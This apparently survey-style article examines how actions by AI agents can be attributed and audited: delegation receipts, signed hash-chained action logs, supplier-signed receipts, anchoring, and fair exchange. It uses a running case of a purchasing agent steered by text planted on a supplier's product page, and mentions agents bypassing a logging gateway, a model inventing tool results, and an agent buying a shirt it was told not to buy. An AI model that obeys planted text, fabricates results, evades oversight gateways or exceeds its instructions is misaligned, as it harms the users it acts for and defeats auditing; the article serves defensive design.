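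All three designs got the same perfect score, so this test doesn't show that co-signing is better. The keys were safe throughout, and the linked list works well under that condition. With no failures in 1,000 trials of each combination of design and attack, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.38%. That figure isn't the chance of a successful attack, because Liu and Yu chose the alterations themselves. They describe the result as a check that their program enforces its own rules, not a measure of security in the open world, where attackers can try other methods.

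The live test is closer to ordinary use. It used separate programs on one laptop for the parent's signing service, the child's agent and a tool. For each task, the parent found the child's agent and sent it a request. The agent then called the tool, and a language model on the same laptop wrote the reply. Each condition had 30 tasks.

| Condition | Average time per task | A false parent, signed with the child's key alone |
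|---|---|---|
| No signed records | 770.8 ms | No records to check |
| Signed linked list | 826.2 ms | Accepted |
| Co-signed chain | 813.1 ms | Rejected |

Co-signing added 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%. The linked list took longer even though it does less work, so chance variation between runs probably explains much of these differences. In the separate timings, which are more informative, issuing the child's co-signed record took 11.6 milliseconds and checking the whole chain took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 to write its reply. On three Amazon cloud servers, issuing took about 3.7 milliseconds and checking about 5.0, but that test didn't use encrypted connections or a separate service to guard the keys.

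Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. But Liu and Yu controlled both "firms" in every test, so the results don't show how often a real software company would refuse a request to co-sign or fail to answer it.

### Tokens that travel with the job

*HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) puts the whole delegation history into one token. The token identifies the person who gave permission, records their intent and lists any permitted tools, and each agent in the chain adds a signed entry. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the token offline. Because of this offline design, there is no central list of revoked tokens to consult. Tokens instead expire, by default after 24 hours.

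Unlike Nelson, Dalugoda allows ordinary language in the scope, so it could include "examination gloves, at most $500". But HDP only records the limit and leaves enforcement to other software. Version 0.1 also uses the issuer's key for every signature in the chain. An entry that names the purchasing firm is therefore a statement by the token's issuer, and the firm could deny it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for a later version. The security analysis excludes theft of the issuer's key, which would let a thief write the entire history.

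*AIP* (the Agent Identity Protocol; Prakash, 2026) focuses on narrowing permissions as agents pass them on. An agent that holds a token can add a block of further restrictions before handing it to another agent, and a checker applies all the restrictions. Prakash designed AIP for two common protocols: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents call tools, and Agent2Agent, through which they pass jobs to one another. A scan of about 2,000 MCP servers found none with authentication.

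In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks. As with the altered chains, AIP's own designer ran these tests. Liu and Yu note that neither AIP nor HDP requires the parent to co-sign a handover.

### Payment mandates and spending limits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. An intent mandate records what a buyer wants, and on what conditions, so that the agent can make purchases while she is away. A cart mandate records the exact goods and price she approves when she is present. In the glove purchase, an intent mandate could contain the $500 limit, while a cart mandate would show that she agreed to buy 40 boxes from this supplier for $480. The cart mandate is much stronger evidence against her, though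 she would have signed it without knowing about the planted text.

A spending limit needs more than a signature if an agent can place several orders. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent each try to spend $480 at the same moment. Each sees $500 left in the budget and goes ahead, so the clinic spends $960. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the payments firm ChainIT, proposes that the software reserve the money before it authorises anything. The first request would then reserve $480, leaving only $20, which is too little for the second.

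The design sets separate limits for each payment and for the total, and ties a person's approval to a digest of the exact transaction, including the payee, the amount and the destination. If somebody changes the destination account after the person approves, the digest changes and the approval no longer applies. An agent may pay without asking as long as it stays within its limits, but a new payee or a higher amount requires a person's approval with a biometric check. If the clinic had never paid this supplier before, the glove order might have waited for the buyer's approval, though she might not have noticed anything wrong.

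### Meaning, attention and keys

The manipulated glove order broke none of the buyer's rules, since it was for gloves, cost less than $500 and arrived before Friday. She would presumably have preferred to pay $390 for the same gloves, but she never wrote that down, and a rule such as "pick the best value" would be hard to express as an operation and a resource. Nelson calls this the semantic gap and gives the example of a user who lets an agent write to her calendar but doesn't mean to let it delete every event.

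Nelson's partial remedy is to run the agent first in a sandbox, with fake data and no real effects. Software records every resource the agent tries to use and drafts a scope from that list for the user to edit and sign. This should produce tighter permissions than guesswork. A trial with fake catalogues wouldn't have protected the clinic, though. It would have shown that the purchasing agent needed permission to order gloves, which was true whether or not someone had tampered with a product page.

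The receipt can also list which sources may give the agent instructions, for example the user but not a web page. But the check runs only if the action is labelled with its source, and the purchasing agent's software would probably have labelled the order as the user's instruction, which in a sense it was.

Users may sign permissions without reading them. When an agent needs to do something outside its scope, it can ask the user for a "micro-receipt" that covers just that action. Nelson warns that a malicious operator could send many requests in quick succession until the user stops checking them, and suggests a minimum interval between requests. That seems sensible, but the draft includes no measurements of how people respond. It also describes a "guided mode" in which software observes the agent, drafts the scope, approves it and completes the receipt in a single call. An operator may choose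 this mode if it trusts the agent's behaviour. The resulting receipt might look identical to one that the user had read carefully.

Nelson recommends that users keep their signing keys in secure hardware and replace them at least every 90 days, or whenever a staff change affects who can use them. Receipts signed with the old key remain valid until they expire, so if the buyer leaves the clinic on Tuesday, her permission to order gloves lasts until Friday unless someone revokes it.

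The draft requires someone who loses a signing key to revoke every active receipt at once, but she must sign each revocation with the lost key. Elsewhere, the draft also allows the operator or a designated platform authority to revoke receipts. They can do it for her, but this means relying on the operator again.

A stolen key is worse, because the thief's receipts are indistinguishable from the buyer's. Nelson says the protocol provides "non-repudiation", meaning that a signer cannot later deny having signed, but by Nelson's definition a valid receipt proves only that the holder of the private key authorised its contents. The receipt is fairly good evidence against the buyer if she keeps the key in a chip on her own phone, but much weaker evidence if the software company manages the key for her.

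## How an action is recorded and who signs the record

The buyer's delegation receipt can't show whether anybody placed the order. Showing that requires an action receipt. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) cites seven other Internet-Drafts for similar records and adds an eighth, dated August 2026. Sahu's format is small enough to fill in by hand, and anyone with the file and the signer's public key can check it offline.

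### A receipt for the gloves

Suppose the purchasing firm's software keeps a text file with one line for each thing its agent does. Line 1 records the price comparison, line 2 the order and line 3 the payment. Line 2 could look like this, except that the real one would have no line breaks and the values ending in dots would be 64 or 128 characters long:

```
{"step_id":"step-2",
 "action_id":"place_order",
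 "params":{"total_cents":48000, "boxes":40,
           "item":"examination gloves",
           "supplier":"gloves.example",
           "permission":"a41f..."},
 "success":true,
 "ts_ms":1788862440000,
 "actor":{"agent":"purchasing-agent", "user":"clinic-buyer"},
 "prev_hash":"5b0e...",
 "public_key":"c27d...",
 "signature":"e91a..."}
```

The `params` entry holds any details the firm chooses. The price is in cents because programs differ in how they write decimals, and a single different character would invalidate the signature. The format has no field for the buyer's permission, so the digest of her delegation receipt also goes in `params`. The `ts_ms` entry gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, here 10:14 on 8 September 2026 (UTC) by the firm's own clock. The `actor` entry is optional, and Sahu warns that the names in it may be only the signer's own claim. No field identifies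 the operator or the beneficiary.

The signature doesn't cover the whole line. To get the exact bytes to sign, the software leaves out the public key and the signature, removes any spaces between items and puts the contents of `params` in alphabetical order. The result is a single string, broken here to fit the page:

```
{"step_id":"step-2","action_id":"place_order","params":{"boxes":40,
"item":"examination gloves","permission":"a41f...","supplier":
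"gloves.example","total_cents":48000},"success":true,"ts_ms":
1788862440000,"actor":{"agent":"purchasing-agent","user":
"clinic-buyer"},"prev_hash":"5b0e..."}
```

Two programs that store the details in different orders will therefore sign the same bytes.

The `prev_hash` value is the SHA-256 digest of line 1. According to Sahu, the other drafts call for converting the previous record to a standard form before hashing it, or for leaving out its signature. Sahu hashes the line exactly as it appears in the file, so checkers don't need to agree on a standard form. Because the signature on line 2 covers `prev_hash`, it commits the firm to line 1 as well.

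### Checking the file

A checker works through the file and does six things with each line:

1. It reads the line as JSON, the structured text format used above.
2. It confirms that the required fields are there and have the right types.
3. It rebuilds the signed bytes.
4. It verifies the signature with the public key in the line.
5. It hashes the previous line and compares the result with `prev_hash`, which the first line must not have.
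6. It compares the public key with the one it already holds for the purchasing firm, which must have come from somewhere other than the file.

Sahu insists on step 6, because otherwise a stranger could write the purchasing firm's entire history with keys of his own.

Now suppose somebody wants the gloves to look cheaper, and edits line 2 after the software has written line 3.

| Change | Check of line 2 | Check of line 3 |
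|---|---|---|
| Lower the price from 48000 to 39000 | Fails at step 4 | Fails at step 5 |
| Lower the price and re-sign line 2 with some other key | Fails at step 6 | Fails at step 5 |
| Add an extra label that the format doesn't define | Passes | Fails at step 5 |
| Lower the price, then rewrite and re-sign lines 2 and 3 with the firm's key | Passes | Passes |

The draft includes a worked example of the simplest case, with real keys. The example changes the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two lines. A correct checker must then report a bad signature on line 1 and a broken link at line 2.

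Software may add its own fields to a receipt, such as the extra label on line 2. The signature doesn't cover these fields, but the digest in the next line does. If line 2 were the last in the file, nobody would notice the label.

The bottom row matters most for attribution because the purchasing firm has the signing key. Its receipts are well protected against a clerk or an intruder who can edit the file without being able to sign, but not against the firm itself.

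A receipt can pass all six checks and still be false. In a test in *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a checker for a similar kind of record rejected all 144 structural alterations but accepted all 16 misleadingly worded claims, because it was designed only to detect tampering.

Sahu reports that commercial Mac software already writes receipts in this format, but doesn't say how many users it has. The draft also lists four "independent" programs that can check the receipts, though two of them seem to be parts of the same command-line tool.

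### Who holds the key

Sahu's signer is a control point beside the agent, so in practice the operator would hold the key. Other designs give the key to someone else. In the table, a "runtime" is the software that runs an AI model and carries out its requests to use tools, and a "gateway" is a separate program that the agent's outgoing requests pass through.

| Who signs | Whom the reader must trust | What a dishonest signer could do |
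|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent's runtime | The purchasing firm | Sign for a price comparison that never took place |
| A gateway run by the purchasing firm | The purchasing firm | The same, or send the order around the gateway |
| The clinic's own computer | The clinic and anyone with administrator access | Rewrite the history of an order it regrets |
| The supplier | The supplier | Sign for 40 boxes when the agent ordered 20 |

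Most designs are in the top two rows. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven receipt systems and scores none of them as having the receiving service sign. That may be slightly harsh on Signet, which, by Figuera's own description, lets a tool's server sign its responses with its own key.

Abhinaba Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes using receipts to catch an AI model that invents results. When the model asks for a tool, the runtime calls it, signs a record of the call and returns the output with the receipt's identifier. The model never has the signing key, so it can't produce a receipt for a search that didn't happen. If the purchasing agent claimed to have compared three suppliers, software could check for three receipts.

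These receipts are much less useful to an investigator who doubts the firm. They rely on HMAC, which uses the same secret to create a signature and to check it. The firm would have to give her the secret before she could check a receipt, and she could then forge receipts herself.

A gateway helps when somebody has hijacked the agent, because the agent doesn't control the program that holds the signing key. In *Epistemic Guard* (2026), the receipts come from a proxy outside the agent's process, and the software offers no way to sign the model's prose or untrusted text from a tool. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft by Tom Farley, puts the gateway between the agent and its MCP tools. The gateway records which tool the agent asked for, when, and whether it allowed the request, but not the content of the request.

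*CATP* (2026) requires its software to save the decision to disk before the action goes ahead, so a full disk stops the order instead of producing an unrecorded one. The receipt also contains a digest of the rules in force at the time. If the purchasing firm tightened its rules after a complaint, it couldn't pass off the new version as the one its agent had followed without forging the receipt. The firm could do that, however, because as the operator it runs the gateway and has the key.

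### A log on the user's own computer

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own hardware. Agents submit their actions to Zhang's program, PunkGo, which runs on the user's machine. PunkGo checks whether the agent may act on the target, sets aside part of the agent's budget, adds the action to a log built on a Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

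The user can require agents to get her approval for certain actions. If she refuses one, the agent still loses a fifth of the budget set aside for that action, which discourages agents from repeatedly asking her until she gives in.

Zhang tested the log by bypassing PunkGo and editing the third of five recorded actions directly in the database. The original proof no longer matched. In another test, all 15 permitted actions left records and the 5 forbidden ones left none. PunkGo omits forbidden actions by design, but this means an investigator could not tell from the log that the agent had tried to buy toner before it bought gloves.

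Recording an action takes about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handles around 400 actions a second. The proof that one action is in a log of 10,000 is only 448 bytes long, but producing it took 19 milliseconds. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the program reloads every digest for each proof. This performance is probably fine for one person's agents, but not for a purchasing firm.

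PunkGo delivers less than the word "complete" suggests. An agent runs commands outside PunkGo and then submits digests of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the digests have the right format, but not that they correspond to any real input or output. Zhang says plainly that PunkGo records what agents claim.

Anyone with full administrator access, which on a personal computer normally includes the user, can also stop the program, alter the database and rebuild the tree. The buyer could therefore use the log fairly well to see what her agent had reported doing, but the supplier would have no particular reason to believe it. Zhang suggests special hardware and outside copies of the tree's root as remedies, but PunkGo has neither yet. PunkGo would also miss most of the glove order, because both agents run on other firms' computers.

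### A receipt signed by the supplier

Figuera proposes that the receiving service, here the supplier, sign the receipt, because it saw the order arrive and doesn't work for the purchasing firm. Figuera's protocol, Sello, publishes each receipt in a public log but encrypts it so that only the agent's owner (here the user) can read it. For this, the user needs a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a matching private key, which is the only way to decrypt it.

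It is easiest to begin with a simpler order, in which the clinic's own agent buys directly from the supplier.

1. The buyer's software creates the two encryption keys and keeps the private one.
2. The server that issues the agent's access token puts the public key inside the token and signs the token.
3. The agent presents the token with its order. The supplier checks the token's signature, takes out the buyer's key and accepts or refuses the order.
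4. The supplier writes a receipt with the type of action, a digest of the request, a digest of its reply, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt with the buyer's key, then signs the package with its own key.
5. The supplier sends the package to a log named in the token. The log adds it and returns a proof.
6. Later, the buyer's software hashes the token and asks the log for every package labelled with that digest.
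7. It checks the log's proof, looks up the supplier's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The token contains the clinic's key because the supplier has no other way of knowing who owns the agent. If the supplier asked the agent for a key, a hijacked agent could send an attacker's, and the clinic would be unable to read the receipt. Swapping the key inside the token breaks the issuer's signature. Figuera searched the existing token standards and found none that put the owner's key inside the signed token.

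In the original glove order, the purchasing agent would present a token for the purchasing firm's account, so the purchasing firm could read the supplier's receipt but the clinic could not. For the clinic to read it, the purchasing firm would need a token containing the clinic's key, and the clinic would need a copy of that token to find the receipt. The clinic could at least get a receipt for the hand-over, since Sello also treats an agent that takes on a job as a service. But Figuera's model has one owner and one agent, and longer chains would need more work.

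Neither an operator nor a hijacked agent can forge these receipts without the supplier's signing key. If the key is stolen, Sello uses the time the log added a receipt, not the time written inside it, to decide whether the receipt came before the key was revoked. If a thief steals the key on Monday and the supplier revokes it on Wednesday, a forgery logged on Thursday fails even if it is dated the previous week. Forgeries logged before the revocation still pass.

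The encryption hides the contents of a receipt but not its label, so anyone watching the log can see which service signed it and count the receipts that belong to one token. A competitor might learn from this how often a customer buys from a given supplier. The buyer gets only digests of the order and the reply unless the supplier adds more, so she needs her own copies to compare with them. If she loses her private key, she loses access to all her past receipts.

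All of this assumes an honest supplier, but in the glove example the supplier's owner is the culprit. He could issue an accurate receipt for 40 boxes at $480 without mentioning the text he had planted. A receipt for the product page would be more useful, because it would contain a digest of what the supplier sent. But people can usually view a product page without a token, so Sello would produce no receipt. Even if a token were used, the owner could sign the digest of a page without the planted text. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several independent services, which would help expose an invented order but not a real one obtained by manipulation.

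The protocol needs little computation or storage. A finished package takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order. In a benchmark that Figuera, the protocol's designer, ran on an Apple M2 laptop, a service needed about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and a user needed about 0.28 to verify one. At the rate measured for batches, checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. The times exclude the delay of reaching a real log, because the benchmark used a mock-up running inside the same program. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that receipts would overburden services.

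### Why a supplier would bother

Figuera writes that services wouldn't issue Sello receipts in 2026, because no law required it and no customers were asking for it. The paper, dated 30 May 2026, reports zero adoption, and there is no obvious sign of an adopter since.

A supplier's signature is mainly evidence against the supplier, which is a more basic problem than a lack of publicity. If the clinic denies having ordered anything, the supplier's own signed receipt won't help the supplier much, but the buyer's signed permission would. The clinic would want the supplier's signature in case the gloves never arrive. The two sides might therefore make a trade, with the supplier issuing a signed receipt to any agent that presents a signed permission. Shops already send order confirmations, so signing them would not be a big change, though publishing them in a log might be.

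Figuera describes three things that could change the incentives: a legal requirement, customers who pay more for receipts, and payment systems that pay only services that issue them. The last looks the most promising to automate, because the payment system could enforce it even if individual buyers don't care about receipts. *XAIP Receipts* (xkumakichi, 2026), a July Internet-Draft, also includes an adoption path through agent-payment protocols.

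*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) describes a system that compensates people for damage done by agents and grades the evidence for each claim, partly by who signed it. A receipt signed with a key held in the operator's software goes to arbitration instead of the quicker default settlement. A stronger grade requires the signature of the infrastructure provider on whose system the agent acted. The best evidence needs no trusted signer, because anyone can replay the action against public data. Customers who wanted to avoid arbitration would therefore have a reason to prefer services that sign receipts.

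### Anchoring the record outside

When a firm can rewrite its own records, the usual remedy is anchoring, which means regularly storing a digest of them somewhere the firm can't change it.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what anchoring adds to a hash chain and a Merkle tree. Their software groups events into batches, of 100 in the main tests, and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. If Mₜ is the root of the tree for batch t and H is the hash function, it then computes

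Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. Each R therefore depends on every earlier batch, and a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The software posts R, which is 32 bytes long, to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single firm can edit it.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten different places and recorded how often each version of the system noticed.

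| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | All of these, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later record contained its digest. The most important case, in the bottom row, is a purchasing firm that shows one log to the clinic and another to the supplier. Each log is consistent and passes every internal check, so only a comparison with the anchored values reveals the second version. If a firm edits a record and then recomputes everything that follows, it has in effect made a second version, which only anchoring would catch.

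Each cell has ten attempts, so these percentages are best read as a check that the software does what its design implies. The test assumes that the unaltered version reached the blockchain. The firm can still rewrite its records of recent events until the next anchor, and nobody can trust what the machine records after an intruder takes it over.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 in fees on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates combine measurements from 100 test transactions with assumed prices. At one event per second, batches of 100 would give the firm up to 100 seconds to rewrite an event before it was anchored. Batches of ten would cut this to 10 seconds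 but raise the fees on the cheaper network to $22.95.

Flight Recorder also specifies more detailed records than most receipt formats. They include digests of the sources an agent read, the prompt a person saw when she approved an action, and a link to the event in which another agent handed over the job. In the gloves case, the records could preserve both a fingerprint of the doctored product page and what the buyer saw on her screen. The detail also makes the records easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers more or less concede that a crude text search is a weak baseline.

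An anchor contains none of this detail. If the purchasing firm loses the underlying records or refuses to hand them over, the clinic has only a 32-byte number that proves a log once existed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare anchoring records on a blockchain with using signed digests, transparency logs or timestamping authorities. They argue that a blockchain's distinctive benefit is that the parties to a dispute needn't have agreed beforehand whom to trust. They didn't test the alternatives, and they accept that a log or a timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper for parties who can agree. The clinic could name a log in its contract with its software company, but it has no such contract with the supplier.

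For those who choose a log, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design, usually called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. The IETF published it in June 2026 as an RFC with the status of Proposed Standard, which gives it much more standing than any of the receipt drafts. The design was intended for software supply chains, but it works for any signed statement, and Sahu cites several drafts that would adapt it to agents' actions.

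In SCITT, whoever makes a statement signs it and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its list and returns a signed proof. SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", which is confusing here because it shows that the service registered a statement, not that an agent did anything. The service must also register its admission rules, so an auditor can later repeat the checks the service should have made. A firm can register one statement with several services, and anyone can check the proofs offline.

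The purchasing firm could keep its receipts in Sahu's format and register the digest of the latest line every hour. Birkholz and colleagues are clear that the firm could still register false statements, or only some of its statements. They advise a reader to reject any statement that lacks a proof from a service the reader trusts. If the clinic put that rule in its contracts, the firm could no longer rely on an unregistered receipt written after the dispute began.

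## What breaks an audit trail

Suppose the clinic's own agent places twenty orders in a month with one access token, and each supplier files a receipt in a transparency log. When the buyer requests every receipt for that token, the log returns only ten. Each has a valid signature and a proof that it is in the log.

The buyer can verify that all ten receipts are genuine, but they cover only half of what happened, and checking them will not reveal the missing receipts. Figuera, who uses the same numbers, points out that such a proof only shows whether a particular receipt is in the log.

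### Entries that a log fails to return

When a search of the log misses entries, the log's keeper may be hiding them, or the cause may be more ordinary. The search index may lack entries that the underlying tree contains, or the buyer may have searched the wrong log. Sigstore Rekor, the public log that Figuera's protocol Sello uses as its reference, may need extra software before anyone can search it by token.

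Figuera describes three ways to get a complete answer:

- **A signed answer.** The keeper signs a statement that these are all the matching entries in a tree of a given size. If a missing entry turns up later, the statement is evidence against the keeper. This needs a query format that Sello doesn't yet have.
- **A full download.** The buyer fetches the entire log and searches it herself. She can also rebuild the tree and compare its root, so the keeper can't leave anything out. At 467 bytes per receipt, ten million receipts come to about 4.7 gigabytes, which is manageable for an auditor but excessive for a buyer with one question.
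- **Several logs.** Each supplier submits its receipts to more than one log, and the buyer searches them all. A dishonest keeper can then hide a receipt only if every other log that received it does the same. Suppliers have to do more work, for a record they had little reason to publish in the first place.

Sello's first version guarantees none of this.

### Actions that nobody recorded

Even a complete answer from the log includes only what somebody put there. Hash chains have the same limit, and Sahu warns against treating one as a list of everything the agent did. The signer may have skipped an action deliberately or because of a bad setting.

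An investigator can find the omission only by comparing the log with something outside it. If the bank shows a $480 payment and the purchasing firm has no matching order, a record is missing. Figuera suggests comparing an agent's own activity log with the receipts that services sign, and treating any mismatch as a warning. This should work well for payments but will work less well for reading a product page, since the shop may keep no record of who looked.

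Figuera also sketches a "heartbeat", in which certain services issue a receipt every few seconds whether or not the agent has called them. Missing heartbeats would suggest that somebody is suppressing records. At one every ten seconds, each service would add 2,880 receipts in an eight-hour day. The operator could block the heartbeats too, so Figuera would send some directly to the user. Even if no heartbeats were missing, the agent could still have placed an order with a service outside the scheme.

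### The completeness claim in *Bounded Agents*

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, claims to have solved the problem of unrecorded actions. In this design, every tool call goes through a gateway outside the AI model. The gateway makes six checks, including whether the evidence store is reachable, and refuses the action if it isn't. If all six checks pass, the gateway writes a record to the store before allowing the action, so Muruaga calls the audit trail "complete (no executed action lacks evidence)".

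The conclusion follows if every action goes through the gateway and the store never loses a record. The first condition depends on how the agent and its accounts are set up. If the purchasing agent can run its own code with an open internet connection, or use a browser with a saved password, it can order toner without going through the gateway. An employee of the purchasing firm could also log in to the same supplier account and order by hand. The conclusion therefore holds only for actions that go through the gateway.

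An operator can bring more actions within that boundary by letting only the gateway hold the supplier credentials and blocking the agent's other routes to the internet. The agent then becomes less flexible, and a fault in the evidence store stops all its work.

Muruaga's tests cover what happens inside the gateway. The software refused an action when the evidence store was down, and 99 simulated delegation chains, some with a store failure partway through, all ended as expected. These results support the claim that the gateway won't act without a record, but they don't rule out an agent bypassing the gateway. The reported delay of 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile also excludes the time to write to the store, which is the delay that recording before execution adds.

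The design also assumes that nobody can compromise the store or the gateway. This is reasonable if the worry is a hijacked agent, but much less reasonable if the clinic suspects the purchasing firm, which probably runs both the store and the gateway.

Writing the record first can produce the opposite error, a record of an action that never took place. If the gateway crashes after recording the glove order but before sending it, the trail contains an order that the supplier never received. A second record, written after the action, would show how it ended. A crash could prevent that record too, but an investigator who found only the first record would at least know to ask the supplier.

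### Receipts that the other side withholds

The clinic could instead rely on the supplier to sign for each order, but the supplier might accept the order and never send the receipt. Asking for the receipt first shifts the risk to the supplier, because the agent could take the receipt and not pay.

Adding more messages doesn't make an exchange fair, because each message gives something only to its recipient. In any fixed sequence, one side will be the first to have everything it wants, and it can stop there. Even and Yacobi pointed out the difficulty for contract signing in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner published an impossibility result for exchanges in general in 1999. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* also states that contract signing cannot be fair without a trusted third party. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for a model in which messages arrive within a known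 time, so slow networks are not the cause.

*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for an exchange to be fair. If both sides follow the rules and offer what they promised, each must get the other's item. An honest side must always reach an end, whether success or cancellation. If the other side cheats, an honest side must not lose anything valuable. Two firms that distrust each other can't meet all three requirements without somebody they both trust, so a better receipt format alone can't guarantee them a receipt for every action.

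For the gloves, a payment service could hold the $480 until the supplier's signed receipt arrives, then release the money to the supplier and the receipt to the clinic. The service would charge a fee, add some delay and see every order. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a cheaper way to exchange signatures, in which the third party steps in only if one side cheats or crashes. Either side can end the exchange promptly without the other's cooperation, but both still have to agree on the third party beforehand.

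If an exchange fails, the third party must be able to fix it. Pagnia and colleagues discuss items it can replace, such as a missing signature on a contract, and items it can cancel, such as a card payment, although many payments can be reversed for only a few weeks. The third party must also check that each side sends what it agreed to send. In one of their examples, two people agree to exchange identity cards, but one sends today's weather forecast instead. A third party can easily check a receipt's format and signature, but it would have to see the order to check that the receipt describes it accurately.

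Attribution may require less than a fair exchange. If the clinic can prove that the supplier received a valid order and refused to sign for it, an investigator knows nearly as much as she would have learned from the receipt. Pagnia and colleagues use the term "weak fairness" for a similar guarantee, that an honest party can prove to a court or other arbiter that it followed the protocol. They also warn that lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes uncertain.

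### The newest records

A firm can also cut the newest records off the end of its chain without breaking a link. This makes a bad order especially easy to hide soon after the mistake, when the incriminating records are still the newest.

The smallest remedy Sahu describes is a signed statement containing the chain's identifier, the number of records and the digest of the latest record. If the clinic holds a statement for 100 records, the firm can't present 95 as the full log. The statement is tiny, so the main difficulty is getting it to an outsider who will keep it. Sahu left it out of the required format because some of the intended machines have no outside connection.

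As with any anchor, records written since the last statement can still disappear, so it would make sense to send an extra statement after any large payment.

### Stolen keys and false clocks

Someone who steals the purchasing firm's signing key can falsify its log as freely as the firm could. Anchoring exposes changes to earlier entries, but not a fake order added at the end. Someone can detect the fake order only by noticing that the supplier or the bank has no matching record.

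Secure hardware can stop a thief from copying the key, but malicious software on the firm's computer may still be able to use the hardware to sign. Replacing keys more often limits the damage but means issuing and tracking more of them. Once the owner revokes a stolen key, everyone who checks signatures must find out. Sello lets users keep a copy of its key registry for 24 hours, so a forged receipt could still be accepted for most of a day after the revocation.

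A dishonest firm can also report a key theft after a bad order and claim that the thief placed it. The signature doesn't show whether the firm or a thief used the key, but outside records may.

The time in a receipt also depends on the signer. Suppose the buyer's permission ended on Friday at 17:00 and the purchasing agent placed the order on Saturday morning, but the firm's clock was a day slow. The receipt would have a valid signature and show that the order was placed on Friday morning, before the permission ended.

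Sahu recommends getting a time-stamping authority to sign the latest digest along with the time on its own clock, which proves that the records existed by then. This isn't quite enough for the late order, because the firm could say that it wrote the record on Friday and only had it stamped on Saturday. But if the clinic also has a stamped digest from Friday at 17:00 that covers 99 records, and the order is record 100, the order entered the log after the permission ended. The firm would then have to explain why it took so long to record a morning order. Two stamps, one before the record and one after, give a usable range for when it was logged. They cost little, though everyone has to trust the authority's clock.

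### Collusion and repeated events

If the purchasing firm and the supplier jointly sign for 40 boxes that nobody ordered and bill the clinic, both signatures are valid. Figuera accepts that a single receipt can't reveal the fraud. Comparing receipts from independent services would help, since a real order should also involve a bank and a carrier. However, more services would then have to issue receipts.

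A dishonest supplier can also reuse a real order by encrypting and signing the old details again. The new package has different bytes, so the clinic seems to have ordered twice. To prevent this, Sello counts two receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, type of action, digests of request and reply, and time to the nearest second.

The supplier can easily get around that rule, because it writes the time in the receipt and could date the copy two seconds later. The rule could also merge two genuine orders if two copies of an agent sent identical requests in the same second and got identical replies. It would be safer for the buyer's software to put a unique number in each request, so that a second receipt with the same number would be an obvious duplicate.

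### Shared accounts

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop's records show an order through the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

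The shop had no reason to refuse, because the agent may have presented a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier.

Sharing an account among several users makes the problem worse. If three employees and two agents all use the clinic's supplier account, even a perfect record of the account's activity leaves five candidates for each order. Sahu's receipts have an optional entry that names an agent and a user, but it doesn't reliably identify who placed the order because the signer fills in the names. An outsider also can't easily tell that an account is shared. Simultaneous logins from two places can suggest sharing, but a single user with an agent on a distant server can produce the same pattern.

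Giving each running agent its own credentials would solve most of this, if the supplier allows several logins under one customer. The clinic would then have to issue and track the credentials, and cancel them when the agents finish.

Separate keys also prevent accidental damage. If two copies of an agent write to the same log, both may read record 7 as the latest and write a record 8 that links to it. Both new records are genuine, but together they break the chain, so the log looks as though someone has tampered with it. Sahu therefore recommends a separate log for each signer. Investigators must then merge the logs themselves, often relying on clocks they have reason to doubt.

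### Records that don't join up

For the shirt case, Luitel proposes a random task reference that travels with every request and appears in every participating company's records. The reference gives no permission by itself. The agent provider signs a record that ties the reference to the user's account, the particular agent and the limits the user approved. At checkout, the shop reads that record, sees that the task doesn't include buying, and blocks the sale.

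Engineers already use similar identifiers to follow one operation between services. It is difficult to get unrelated firms to keep the same one. In doctoral research using data breach records, Luitel found that an organisation's history split into several incomplete ones whenever its identifiers changed or failed to match. The record of the glove order would split in the same way if the purchasing firm replaced the assistant's reference with its own and kept no note of the link.

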